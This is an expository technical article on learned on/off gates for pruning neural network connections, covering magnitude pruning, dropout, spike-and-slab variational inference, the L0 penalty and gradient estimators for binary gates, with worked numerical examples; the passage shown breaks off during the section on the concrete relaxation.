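# Learned On/Off Gates on Neural Network Connections: Finding and Pruning the Subnetwork a Task Needs

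## Connections, gates, pruning and dropout

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. A connection gate is a variable that multiplies a connection's weight by 1, which keeps the connection, or by 0, which removes it. When gates are learned, each has its own probability of being 1, and training adjusts these probabilities together with the weights. Connections whose gates are likely to be 1 form the part of the network that the task seems to need, and the rest can be pruned.

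Most neural networks have more connections than they need. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, drew on more than 300 papers and found that removing parts of a network can shrink it 10 to 100 times without significant loss of accuracy. Researchers arrived at learned gates in two ways. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, started with a penalty on the number of non-zero weights and attached random gates to the weights to make that penalty trainable. Hubin and Storvik (2019) started from Bayesian statistics and proposed the latent binary Bayesian neural network, in which every weight has an on/off indicator and the data determine the probability that it is on.

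### A unit with gates

A unit is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs x, weights w, gates g, bias b and activation function f, the unit computes

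output = f(b + g₁x₁w₁ + g₂x₂w₂ + … + gₙxₙwₙ)

*Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, 2025) uses this form and puts no gate on the bias, so a unit still outputs the constant f(b) when all its gates are closed.

Take a unit with inputs (1, 2, 3), weights (0.5, −1, 0.2) and a bias of 0. With all gates open the sum is 0.5 − 2 + 0.6 = −0.9, and a ReLU turns that into 0. Closing the second gate removes the −2 and raises the sum to 1.1, which the ReLU passes on. A full set of gate values is a mask, and three gates allow eight of them:

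| Gates (1, 2, 3) | Sum | Output with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

For three connections, one could try all eight masks on the data and keep the best. Each additional gate doubles the count, so n connections allow 2ⁿ masks. LeNet-300-100, a small network that researchers often use for recognising handwritten digits, has 784 input pixels, layers of 300 and 100 units, and 10 outputs. That makes 266,200 weights, so the number of possible masks has more than 80,000 digits. The last layer alone, with 1,000 weights, has about 10³⁰¹ possible masks.

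Testing connections one at a time is feasible but can mislead, because how much a connection matters depends on which other gates are open. In the table, closing only the first gate or only the third leaves the output at 0, so for this input both connections look useless. But when the second gate is already closed, closing either of them changes the output.

### Magnitude pruning

Pruning means removing connections or larger parts from a network. The simplest widely used version is magnitude pruning, which treats the absolute size of a weight as a measure of its importance. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained the full network, deleted every weight below a threshold, and retrained the remaining weights. They set each layer's threshold as a multiple of the standard deviation of that layer's weights.

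On LeNet-300-100, this cut about 267,000 parameters to 22,000, a sparsity (share of connections removed) of about 92%, and the error rate fell from 1.64% to 1.59%. On AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, it cut 61 million parameters to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. With retraining, AlexNet's accuracy didn't begin to fall until about a tenth of the connections remained, compared with about a third without retraining. Repeating the cycle of pruning and retraining raised the reduction possible without loss of accuracy on AlexNet from five-fold to nine-fold.

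A weight's size is only a rough guide to what its connection does. In the three-input example, magnitude pruning would delete the weight of 0.2 first, even though its input is 3 and it contributes 0.6 to the sum. The weight of 0.5 has an input of 1, so it contributes only 0.5. An older method, Optimal Brain Damage, uses second derivatives to estimate how much the training error would rise if a weight were removed, which takes more computation. Skaaret-Lund, Storvik and Hubin (2023), in *Sparsifying Bayesian neural networks with latent binary variables and normalizing flows*, object that magnitude pruning is a heuristic without a solid theoretical foundation. This is a strong objection to the theory, but it doesn't affect the measured results.

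### Dropout and DropConnect

Dropout also switches off parts of a network, but its purpose is to reduce overfitting, where a large network fits accidents of its training data and then does badly on new data. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) silenced random units during training. Each time a training example is presented, each unit stays on with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. Because any of the other units may be off, each unit has to be useful in many combinations. The usual value of p is 0.5 for units inside the network and closer to 1 for inputs.

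After training, no units are dropped, and each unit's outgoing weights are multiplied by p so that the next layer receives on average what it received during training. If dropout with p = 0.5 acts on the three inputs of the example, all eight masks in the table are equally likely and their sums average −0.45, exactly the sum that halved weights produce. The averages no longer match after the activation function is applied, since the eight ReLU outputs average 0.275 while the unit with halved weights outputs 0. Srivastava and colleagues present the scaling as an approximation that works well in practice, and their experiments support this.

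Dropout was once close to a default, but it no longer is for the largest models. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared language models trained with and without dropout in a single pass over the text, and found that dropout hurt performance.

DropConnect, described in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (Wan, Zeiler and colleagues, 2013), applies the same idea to connections. For each training example, each weight stays with probability p and otherwise becomes 0. The mask has to change with every example, because sharing one mask across a batch of 128 examples gave too little protection against overfitting. On handwritten digits, a ReLU network with two layers of 800 units had an error of 1.62% with neither method, 1.28% with dropout and 1.20% with DropConnect. Wan and colleagues also considered the scaling step mathematically unjustified,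 particularly for ReLU units. They instead approximated each unit's random sum by a normal distribution, drew samples from it, and averaged them after applying the activation function.

A DropConnect mask has the same form as a set of connection gates, so the methods are easy to confuse. They differ as follows:

- Magnitude pruning ranks the connections by weight after training and deletes the lowest.
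- Dropout and DropConnect sample masks at a rate chosen in advance and then keep everything in the finished network.
- Learned gates fit each gate's probability to the data, and those probabilities decide which connections stay.

Some researchers interpret dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, which brings it closer in theory to learned gates, but the network is still full-sized after training.

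### Where a gate can sit

At the finest level, a gate controls a single weight. A gate can also control a group of weights, such as all the outgoing weights of a unit, so that closing it removes the unit's influence entirely. If the unit is an input, closing the gate removes that input feature, such as a pixel or a patient's age, from the model.

LeNet-300-100 needs 266,200 gates at one per weight, but only 1,184 at one per input to each layer. Removing a whole unit also deletes a row or column from a weight matrix, leaving a smaller matrix that ordinary hardware handles well. Removing scattered weights is more flexible, since it can keep one useful connection of a mostly useless unit, but it leaves gaps in the matrix, and the computer must store the positions of the remaining weights. Han and colleagues put this storage overhead at 15.6% for their pruned layers. Louizos and colleagues defined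 their method for single weights but gated groups of weights in all their experiments. They used one gate per input neuron in fully connected layers and one per output feature map (the grid of values from one filter) in convolutional layers.

Gates can also act on much larger parts. *End-to-End Dynamic Sparsity for Resource-Adaptive LLM Inference* (2026) puts them on whole layers and attention heads of language models. An attention head is a component that carries information between positions in a text. A gate on an edge between two such components controls whether the output of one reaches the other. Researchers use edge gates to look for circuits, the subnetworks behind particular behaviours of a trained model.

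### Static and input-dependent gates

A static gate has the same setting for every input after training, while an input-dependent gate is set anew for each input, based on the input itself or the activity it produces in the network. Hoefler and colleagues make a related distinction between model sparsity, which keeps one pattern for all examples, and ephemeral sparsity, which is determined separately for each example. They count dropout as ephemeral, although its masks are random and don't depend on the input.

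In language models, fixed and input-dependent pruning patterns each have a practical drawback. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) points out that a fixed pattern suits a computer that processes many inputs in one batch, but cannot exploit differences between them. Input-dependent patterns can, but they give each input in the batch a different network. *IG-Pruning* (2025) adds that fixed masks of equal sparsity can perform very differently from one task to another. It therefore prepares several masks in advance and chooses among them for each input.

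Learned connection gates are mainly static. They switch on and off at random during training, but each connection has its own probability of being on, which does not vary with the input. This suits finding the connections a task needs, because the answer has to hold for all the task's inputs. However, if only a few inputs use a connection, a static mask must either keep it for every input or fail on those few.

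### Prior, posterior and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about a quantity by a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before the data are observed, and the posterior is the distribution after. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the data given each possible value of the quantity.

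For a gate, the quantity is whether the connection is on, and the probability that it is on is the inclusion probability. Suppose the prior inclusion probability is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and the observed data are 36 times as probable with the connection as without it. The posterior odds are then 36 to 9, so the posterior inclusion probability is 0.8.

In a real network, this calculation cannot be done one gate at a time, because the likelihood depends on all the gates and weights together. Computing the exact posterior requires summing over all 2ⁿ masks and, for each mask, integrating over the weights. Variational inference instead approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions.

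"Closest" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The divergence of q from p is the average of log(q/p), with the average taken under q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If q gives a gate a probability of 0.8 of being on and p gives it 0.1, the divergence in natural logarithms is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36

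Swapping q and p gives about 1.15, so the measure is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and its direction matters.

Sampling is the main alternative to variational inference. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) let the weights move along random paths that can stick at exactly zero for a while. The share of time a weight spends at zero estimates the posterior probability that its connection is off. In their network for handwritten digits, connections from uninformative pixels had a low probability of being on.

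### Size, uncertainty and explanation

Researchers who use learned gates often want a smaller network, reliable uncertainty estimates and an explanation together, and Høyheim and colleagues name all three as goals of their method. A method can achieve one of these goals without the others.

A smaller network saves memory, energy and sometimes time. Demonstrating these savings requires counting the connections that remain, measuring accuracy at that size, and testing the network on real hardware, since pruning saves no time if the hardware still multiplies by the zeros. Magnitude pruning can do well on all three measures, but it produces a single set of weights and gives no measure of how certain the predictions or the choice of connections are.

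A model's uncertainty is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match results, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the weights from uncertainty about which connections belong in the network, and their model covers both by averaging predictions over many masks. This averaging conflicts with the goal of a small network because it needs many passes through the network. A single pruned subnetwork takes less computation but discards the uncertainty about structure.

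A network with fewer connections leaves less to examine when explaining why an input led to an output. But Høyheim and colleagues concede that earlier gated networks could still contain thousands of weights and nonlinear transformations, enough to hinder interpretation. Hoefler and colleagues found reports of better interpretability in early work on networks with tens to hundreds of parameters, but left open whether the benefit extends to networks with millions or billions. Even a short list of surviving connections shows only how the units are connected, and someone still has to work out what they compute.

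## How a Bayesian objective decides which connections to keep

A Bayesian objective keeps a connection if the data support it strongly enough to outweigh a prior preference for leaving it out, whereas magnitude pruning keeps a connection if its weight is large. Applying the Bayesian rule requires a prior over gates and weights, a family of distributions to approximate the posterior, and a score for each distribution in that family, usually the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

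### The spike-and-slab prior

Under a spike-and-slab prior, each weight either equals exactly zero (the spike) or comes from a broad distribution centred on zero (the slab). For one connection with gate g and weight w, the prior is

g = 1 with probability π, otherwise g = 0

w = 0 if g = 0, and w ~ N(0, σ²) if g = 1

Here π is the prior inclusion probability, and N(0, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Statisticians have used this prior since the 1980s to choose variables in regression, where each gate includes or excludes one variable.

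For their image classifiers, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues set π to 0.10 and σ to 1 for every weight. Hubin and Storvik (2023), in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks under Model and Parameter Uncertainty*, treat π and σ² as unknown. They place priors on each layer's values, tune those priors on the data for up to 20 passes, and then hold them fixed for the main training.

Because the prior's spike is at exactly zero, networks sampled from the posterior are sparse. Bai, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, contrast this with priors that only pull weights towards zero, which leave a dense network that needs a separate pruning rule.

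### The approximate posterior and the ELBO

The approximating distribution, q, has the same spike-and-slab form as the prior, but each connection has its own settings:

- ρ, the posterior inclusion probability
- μ, the mean of the weight when the gate is on
- τ, the standard deviation of the weight when the gate is on

LeNet-300-100 has 266,200 weights, so the gated version has 798,600 numbers to train, three per weight. A Bayesian network without gates has only two per weight, a mean and a standard deviation.

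Training adjusts these numbers to maximise

ELBO = expected log-likelihood − divergence of q from the prior

The expected log-likelihood is the average log-probability of the data over masks and weights sampled from q, so it measures fit. The Kullback-Leibler divergence penalises q for moving away from the prior. The objective works without access to the true posterior because of the identity

log p(data) = ELBO + divergence of q from the posterior

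The left side, called the log evidence, doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Since that divergence is never negative, the ELBO is a lower bound on the log evidence, which explains its name.

### The cost of one connection

When q treats all connections as independent, the divergence from the prior is a sum with one term per connection:

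ρ log(ρ/π) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − π)) + ρ [log(σ/τ) + (μ² + τ²)/(2σ²) − ½]

The part outside the square brackets is the gate's own divergence, which grows as ρ moves away from π in either direction.

The square brackets contain the divergence of the weight's distribution from the slab. The log(σ/τ) term penalizes precision, rising as the posterior becomes narrower than the slab, and the μ² term penalizes large weights. The whole bracket is multiplied by ρ because, when the gate is off, the prior and posterior both put the weight at exactly zero and so do not differ.

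### One gate worked through

Take a prior inclusion probability of 0.1, a slab of N(0, 1) and a posterior weight of N(1, 0.1²). The weight's divergence from the slab is

log(1/0.1) + (1 + 0.01)/2 − ½ ≈ 2.31

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A gain of one nat in log-likelihood means the data are about 2.7 times as probable.

Keeping the connection for certain (ρ = 1) adds log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats for the gate, bringing the total to about 4.61. Dropping it for certain (ρ = 0) adds a total of log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats. The connection must therefore improve the expected log-likelihood by about 4.5 nats to be worth keeping.

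The best ρ is usually neither 0 nor 1. Let G be the gain in expected log-likelihood from opening the gate while the other gates and all the weight distributions stay fixed. Setting the derivative of the ELBO with respect to ρ to zero gives

log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = log(π/(1 − π)) + G − 2.31

In this example, the right side is G − 4.5, so a gain of 6 nats gives ρ ≈ 0.82 and a gain of 3 nats gives ρ ≈ 0.18. With a gain of 6, leaving the gate at 0.82 adds 1.59 nats to the ELBO, compared with 1.39 for a gate that is always on and −0.11 for one that is always off. The objective is therefore higher when the gate stays somewhat uncertain, if the evidence is moderate.

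The prior can change the outcome considerably:

| Prior | ρ for a gain of 3 nats | ρ for a gain of 6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| π = 0.1, σ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| π = 0.5, σ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| π = 0.01, σ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| π = 0.1, σ = 10 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

In the last row, a wider slab raises the precision penalty, even though it looks like a more permissive prior, because it spreads its probability over many large weights that the data rule out. *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (2018) reports the same effect in regression simulations, where inclusion probabilities fell as the slab variance grew.

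The prior inclusion probability matters most for borderline connections. In regression examples from *High-dimensional confounding adjustment using continuous spike and slab priors* (2017), a variable with a coefficient of 0.4 entered the slab whatever the prior weight, and a variable with a coefficient of 0 stayed out except at an extreme setting. For a variable with a coefficient of 0.2, the inclusion probability went from near 1 to near 0 as the prior weight changed.

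### The effect of more data

Suppose that doubling the data doubles the gain from 3 nats to 6. The weight's posterior also narrows, from a standard deviation of 0.1 to about 0.07, which adds about 0.34 nats to the weight's penalty. The inclusion probability rises from 0.18 to 0.76, slightly less than the 0.82 in the table.

The gain and the weight's posterior are separate assumptions in this example. In linear regression they depend on each other. Carbonetto and Stephens (2012), in *Scalable Variational Inference for Bayesian Variable Selection in Regression*, derive the rule for that case, which in the present notation is

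ρ/(1 − ρ) = π/(1 − π) × τ/σ × exp(μ²/(2τ²))

This is again the prior odds multiplied by a factor for the data, called the Bayes factor, which here is τ/σ × exp(μ²/(2τ²)). A weight distributed as N(1, 0.1²), ten standard deviations from zero, is practically certain to stay. With π = 0.1 and σ = 1, a much smaller estimate of 0.3 with the same standard deviation is borderline. Its inclusion probability is almost exactly 0.5, although a conventional significance test would clearly reject zero.

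Evidence for a real connection accumulates much faster than evidence against a useless one. If the estimate stays at 0.3 while the data double, the inclusion probability rises from 0.5 to 0.98. If the estimate is 0, doubling the data lowers the probability only from 0.011 to 0.008. Lowering it to 0.001 takes 100 times the original data, because only the precision penalty lowers a useless connection's probability, and this penalty grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

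### From the ELBO to the L0 penalty

The L0 penalty is a fixed cost for every non-zero weight, whatever its size. Louizos and colleagues derive it from the spike-and-slab ELBO in three steps:

1. They replace each weight's distribution with a single best value. The means and standard deviations disappear, and training optimises ordinary weights together with the gate probabilities.
2. They assume that each open gate costs the same amount, λ, for its weight. In the example above, this replaces the 2.31 nats, which depended on μ and τ, with a constant. They justify this by imagining a separate prior for each weight that adapts until the divergence is about λ.
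3. They drop the gate's own divergence from the prior.

What remains to minimise is

expected loss + λ × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ)

where the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the sum of the gate probabilities is the expected number of open gates.

λ can be read as a penalty in nats per parameter. The Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models, corresponds to a λ of 1 nat. The Bayesian information criterion corresponds to half the logarithm of the sample size, or 5.5 nats for the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. In their main experiment on those digits, Louizos and colleagues used only 0.1 nats per weight. But their gates control groups of weights, and the penalty counts every weight in the group, so keeping an input with 300 outgoing weights adds 30 nats to the penalty.

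If the penalty is assumed to be fixed, the objective no longer distinguishes large weights from small ones, or precise estimates from vague ones. Louizos and colleagues point out that not shrinking the weights can be an advantage, and they show how to add a standard penalty on squared weights for users who want shrinkage.

Dropping the gate's divergence has a larger effect. For binary gates with fixed weights, the part of the objective that depends on one gate is

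ρ × (loss with the gate on − loss with the gate off + λ)

This objective is linear in ρ, so its minimum is at 0 or 1 unless the line is flat. With λ at 4.5 nats, the best ρ is 1 for a gain of 6 nats and 0 for a gain of 3. The ELBO gave 0.82 and 0.18 for the same gains. The objective is linear in each gate's ρ when the others are fixed, so there is always at least one optimum where every gate is fully on or off.

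Under this objective, gradient descent uses the gate probabilities to search gradually through possible masks. A probability of 0.7 partway through training therefore does not mean that the connection has a 70% chance of belonging in the network. An intermediate value at the end usually means that the search has not finished or that the gate hardly matters.

Louizos and colleagues write in their appendix that anyone interested in the uncertainty of the gates should keep the divergence term. Keeping it also allows prior information, such as an expectation that 10% of the gates are open. They describe the L0 objective both as a special case of a variational bound and as a close surrogate for one. "Surrogate" is more accurate, because the divergence penalty is never negative, so removing it can push the objective above the log evidence, where it is no longer a lower bound. This matters little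 if the aim is only a small, accurate network, which needs a mask rather than a probability for each connection.

### Two identical inputs

The full ELBO keeps the gates' uncertainty, but usually with a mean-field approximation, which treats all gates and weights as independent. This approximation can be very inaccurate when two connections can replace each other.

Suppose that two inputs are exact copies of one measurement, and the output depends on that measurement with a weight of 1. The prior inclusion probability is 0.1 and the slab is N(0, 1). Given enough data, the posterior practically rules out the mask with both gates off. The data cannot distinguish the two copies, so each is equally likely to be the one in use. Having both on is possible but less probable, since the prior favours fewer connections. Averaging over the weights gives the exact column of this table:

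| Gates (1, 2) | Exact posterior | Independent gates, 0.52 each | Best independent gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | about 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 0, 1 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The exact inclusion probability of each input is 0.52. Independent gates with these probabilities would leave both inputs off 23% of the time, which ruins the fit. The ELBO penalises this severely because the divergence is very large when q puts probability on masks that have almost none under the posterior. Leaving out a mask with high posterior probability is penalised only lightly. The best independent approximation therefore keeps one input with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.09, at a divergence of only 0.65 nats. The opposite assignment scores equally well, so which copy looks essential depends on where training starts.

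Carbonetto and Stephens observed this in simulations with 1,000 samples and two inputs, only one of which affected the output. When the correlation between the inputs was 0.2, the mean-field probabilities closely matched the exact ones. At 0.8, the exact inclusion probabilities were 0.61 and 0.42, and the approximation overstated the first and understated the second. At 0.99, the exact values were 0.62 and 0.60, but the approximation had two conflicting optima, each of which included a different input with near certainty.

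Some other results remained accurate even at 0.99. The estimated distribution of the number of inputs in the model was off by at most 0.06. A mean-field method can therefore correctly estimate how many connections a task needs while misidentifying which ones. This is often acceptable for compression, since either copy will work, but it is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know which measurement matters.

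Hidden units create the same kind of ambiguity in nearly every network, because swapping two units of a hidden layer, together with all their connections, does not change the network's function. If the prior is the same throughout the layer, the exact posterior gives both arrangements equal probability. All the connections from one input to the first hidden layer therefore have the same inclusion probability, so a cut-off at 0.5 would keep all of them or none.

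The mean-field approximation avoids this problem by concentrating on one arrangement. This false certainty is part of what makes it possible to prune hidden connections by their inclusion probabilities. Those probabilities describe a connection's role in the arrangement that training found, and another training run may find a different one.

### Making the approximation more flexible

Hubin and Storvik call the mean-field approximation "rather crude" and warn that it can mislead, since the probability of including one weight may depend heavily on whether others are present. They let the inclusion probabilities within a layer vary together, using a multivariate normal distribution on the log-odds scale. According to Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, this didn't improve performance in the examples Hubin and Storvik tried.

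Skaaret-Lund and colleagues use normalizing flows instead. A normalizing flow turns a simple random variable into one with a complicated distribution by passing it through a chain of invertible functions. Their flow generates one random multiplier for each input to a layer, and this multiplier scales the means of all the weights leaving that input. The multipliers can depend on one another, so the weights can too.

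They tested the method on a logistic regression with 20 variables, many of them strongly correlated, and 2,000 observations. They fitted each method 100 times and counted a variable as selected if its inclusion probability was above 0.5:

| Method | Relevant variables selected | Irrelevant variables selected |
|---|---|---|
| Carbonetto and Stephens (mean-field) | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, mean-field | 83.8% | 8.4% |
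| Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, normalizing flow | 97.2% | 7.4% |

The flow clearly did best, but the two mean-field methods use the same family of distributions and still differ by almost 16 percentage points in the share of relevant variables they found. Much of the variation must therefore come from how each method searches for the optimum. All 100 fits used the same dataset, so the figures show how reliably each method handles that dataset, not how well it would do on others.

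The flow doesn't remove the basic limitation either, because the gates are still independent. With identical inputs, the flow can learn that one multiplier is near zero whenever the other is large. This represents the choice between the two copies through the sizes of the weights, with both gates open. The method still cannot express that exactly one of the two gates is on.

Flows also require more computation. The exact divergence is intractable with a flow, so Skaaret-Lund and colleagues optimise a looser bound that requires a second flow. On their fully connected network, one pass through the data took about 17 seconds with flows, compared with 4 seconds for their faster mean-field version.

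*Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (Mai, Quiroz and Tran, 2026) keeps the gates independent and changes the objective instead. The method draws many masks from q at once, weights each by how probable it is under the model relative to q, and maximises the logarithm of a kind of average of these weights. One good mask in a batch can then compensate for several bad ones, so q can give some probability to masks that the posterior rules out. For the identical inputs, this makes probabilities near 0.52 acceptable.

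Mai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the optimised inclusion probabilities converge to the exact ones as the number of masks per batch grows, even when the true gates depend on one another. The guaranteed convergence is slow, since halving the worst-case error takes 16 times as many masks. In simulations with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring variables, all four versions of their method estimated inclusion probabilities more accurately than the ordinary ELBO, with both 30 and 1,000 variables.

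The method covers only linear regression with normal noise, because it relies on an exact average over all the weights for each mask, and a neural network has no formula for that average. Even when the individual probabilities are right, masks sampled from independent gates would still include the useless mask that keeps neither copy.

### What the consistency theorems prove

Consistency theorems ask whether a method finds the truth as the amount of data, n, grows without limit. Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, prove such a theorem for the exact spike-and-slab posterior of a deep ReLU network. They assume that

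- the outputs equal an unknown function of the inputs plus standard normal noise
- the function is bounded and has smoothness α, which roughly means α derivatives, with α smaller than the number of inputs p
- p stays fixed as n grows
- the depth of the network grows with the logarithm of n
- all weights lie between −1 and 1, and the prior favours narrow networks with few connections

Under these assumptions, nearly all the posterior probability is on networks whose error is close to n^(−α/(2α + p)), up to logarithmic factors. This is almost the best rate that any method can guarantee for functions of that smoothness, and the method achieves it without knowing α. Polson and Ročková also prove that the posterior probability of using more than a certain number of connections goes to zero. That number grows roughly as n^(p/(2α + p)).

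The rate is slow when there are many inputs. With 10 inputs and a smoothness of 2, halving the error takes about 128 times as much data. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, the same formula gives a factor of more than 10¹¹⁸. Networks learn digits from 60,000 images, so the relevant functions must have much more structure than smoothness alone. Polson and Ročková suggest that their techniques would extend to one such structure, in which a function is composed of simpler ones.

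Their theorem also concerns a posterior that nobody can compute for a network of realistic size. In *Masked Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2023) call computation "almost impossible" for such models, with gates on single connections and unknown smoothness. They gate whole units instead, prove a similar rate, and provide a sampling algorithm for that model.

Bai and colleagues analyse the mean-field approximation itself, which brings the theory closer to practice. They assume a regression with known noise variance and uniformly distributed inputs, hidden layers of equal width, a fixed slab variance, and a target function that a sufficiently sparse network can approximate well. They prove that the q with the highest ELBO concentrates around the target function. For smooth functions with a fixed number of inputs, and a suitable depth and width, the rate of concentration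 is again nearly the best possible.

The mean-field approximation can pass this test and still fail on identical inputs because the theorem is about the function the network computes, and a network that uses the wrong copy of a measurement still computes the right function. Results about the connections need stronger assumptions. For linear regression, Ray and Szabó (2019) prove that a mean-field approximation recovers the true sparse coefficients, but only under conditions that identical inputs cannot satisfy.

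The q that training finds can also be worse than the best q. Ray and Szabó show that a standard algorithm for fitting the approximation can do poorly depending on the order in which it updates the parameters. For networks, Bai and colleagues replace the binary gates with a continuous approximation during training. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover the error this adds, but conjecture from small experiments that the error does no harm.

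The theorem also requires a much stricter prior than most users choose. For a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 300 units, one output and 60,000 training examples, the formula that Bai and colleagues use in their experiments gives a prior inclusion probability of about 1 in 6 million. The network has about 326,000 weights and biases, so the expected number of active ones under this prior is less than one. The connection in the worked example would need a gain of about 18 nats to reach an inclusion probability of 0.5, compared with 4.5 nats under a prior of 0.1. Bai and colleagues caution that the theory justifies their choice only asymptotically. Hubin and Storvik make the same objection and add that the justification depends on a fixed slab variance, which they prefer to learn from the data.

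## Training gates that are either on or off

Both the ELBO and the L0 objective average the loss over random masks, and training has to adjust each gate's probability ρ to lower that average. Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers it.

This calculation does not work for a binary gate. To sample a gate, a computer draws a uniform random number u between 0 and 1, then sets the gate to 1 (open) if u is above 1 − ρ and to 0 (closed) otherwise. If u is 0.7, raising ρ from 0.50 to 0.51 leaves the gate at 1, so the loss does not change. The derivative of the gate with respect to ρ is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist.

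With the other gates fixed, the average loss has a useful gradient for each gate, which is the loss with that gate on minus the loss with it off. Computing this difference exactly takes an extra run of the network for every gate, or 266,200 runs per training step for LeNet-300-100. Practical methods estimate it from one run or a few. The L0 penalty does not require this estimate.

A small example helps to compare the methods. A connection has an input of 1 and a weight of 1, the correct output is 0.4, and the loss is the squared error. The loss is 0.36 with the gate on and 0.16 with it off, so the gate should be off. A gate that could take any value would instead settle at 0.4.

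### The score-function estimator

The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, uses the value of the loss and not its derivative. For each sampled gate g, it computes

loss × (g − ρ)

This estimates the gradient with respect to the gate's log-odds, log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many samples approaches the true gradient, but an estimate from a single sample can be far off.

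Suppose the rest of the network adds a constant 2 to the loss in the example. With ρ = 0.5, an open gate gives a gradient estimate of 2.36 × 0.5 = 1.18, and a closed gate gives 2.16 × (−0.5) = −1.08. Their average, 0.05, is the true gradient, but each sample is off by 1.13. Averaging about 510 samples would reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient.

Subtracting a baseline from the loss reduces the variance. With a baseline of 2.26, the average loss, both samples give exactly 0.05. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, call baselines the most important way to reduce variance. But in a real network, thousands of other gates change the loss at the same time, and a constant baseline cannot remove that noise. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) warns that with few samples even the sign of a gate's gradient is unreliable. Louizos and colleagues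 rejected the estimator because stronger corrections need auxiliary models or several runs of the network.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator uses the binary gate when the network computes its output, but ignores the gate's jump between off and on during backpropagation. It applies the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate directly to the gate's parameter, as if the gate and the parameter were equal. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Hinton.

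The variance is low, but the estimate is biased. The 2013 paper states that the estimate has the right sign for a single layer, but that this is not guaranteed through several. For one gate, the sign is right if the loss only rises or only falls as the gate moves from 0 to 1. In the example, the loss falls and then rises. Its derivative is −0.8 at a closed gate and 1.2 at an open one, so the estimate averages 2ρ − 0.8, while the true gradient is 0.2. At ρ = 0.3 the average estimate is −0.2, so training raises ρ until it reaches 0.4, although the best value is 0.

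*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that "straight-through" refers to two different estimators. One replaces the slope of the jump with a constant, usually 1. The other applies to random binary units and multiplies the gradient by the slope of the curve that turns the parameter into a probability. The 2013 paper tried both and got better results without that slope. *MuProp* (2015) reports that its unbiased estimator significantly outperformed straight-through on some tasks.

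Jia and Rinard (2023), in *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask*, use the constant slope without random sampling. In their method, BinMask, each gate has a real-valued score and is 1 if that score is at least 0. A closed gate still receives a gradient, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is the stored weight times the derivative with respect to the weight in use. That gradient indicates whether reopening the connection would help. The stored weight receives no gradient while the gate is closed, so apart from weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights), it keeps its value until the gate reopens.

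### The binary concrete relaxation

Another approach replaces the jump with a smooth curve. Let a, the gate's location, be its log-odds of being open. A binary gate is 1 when a + log u − log(1 − u) is positive. Maddison and colleagues instead set

g = sigmoid((a + log u − log(1 − u))/β)

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a temperature. The randomness now comes entirely from u, which does not depend on a, so software can differentiate g with respect to a. This rewriting is called the reparametrization trick.

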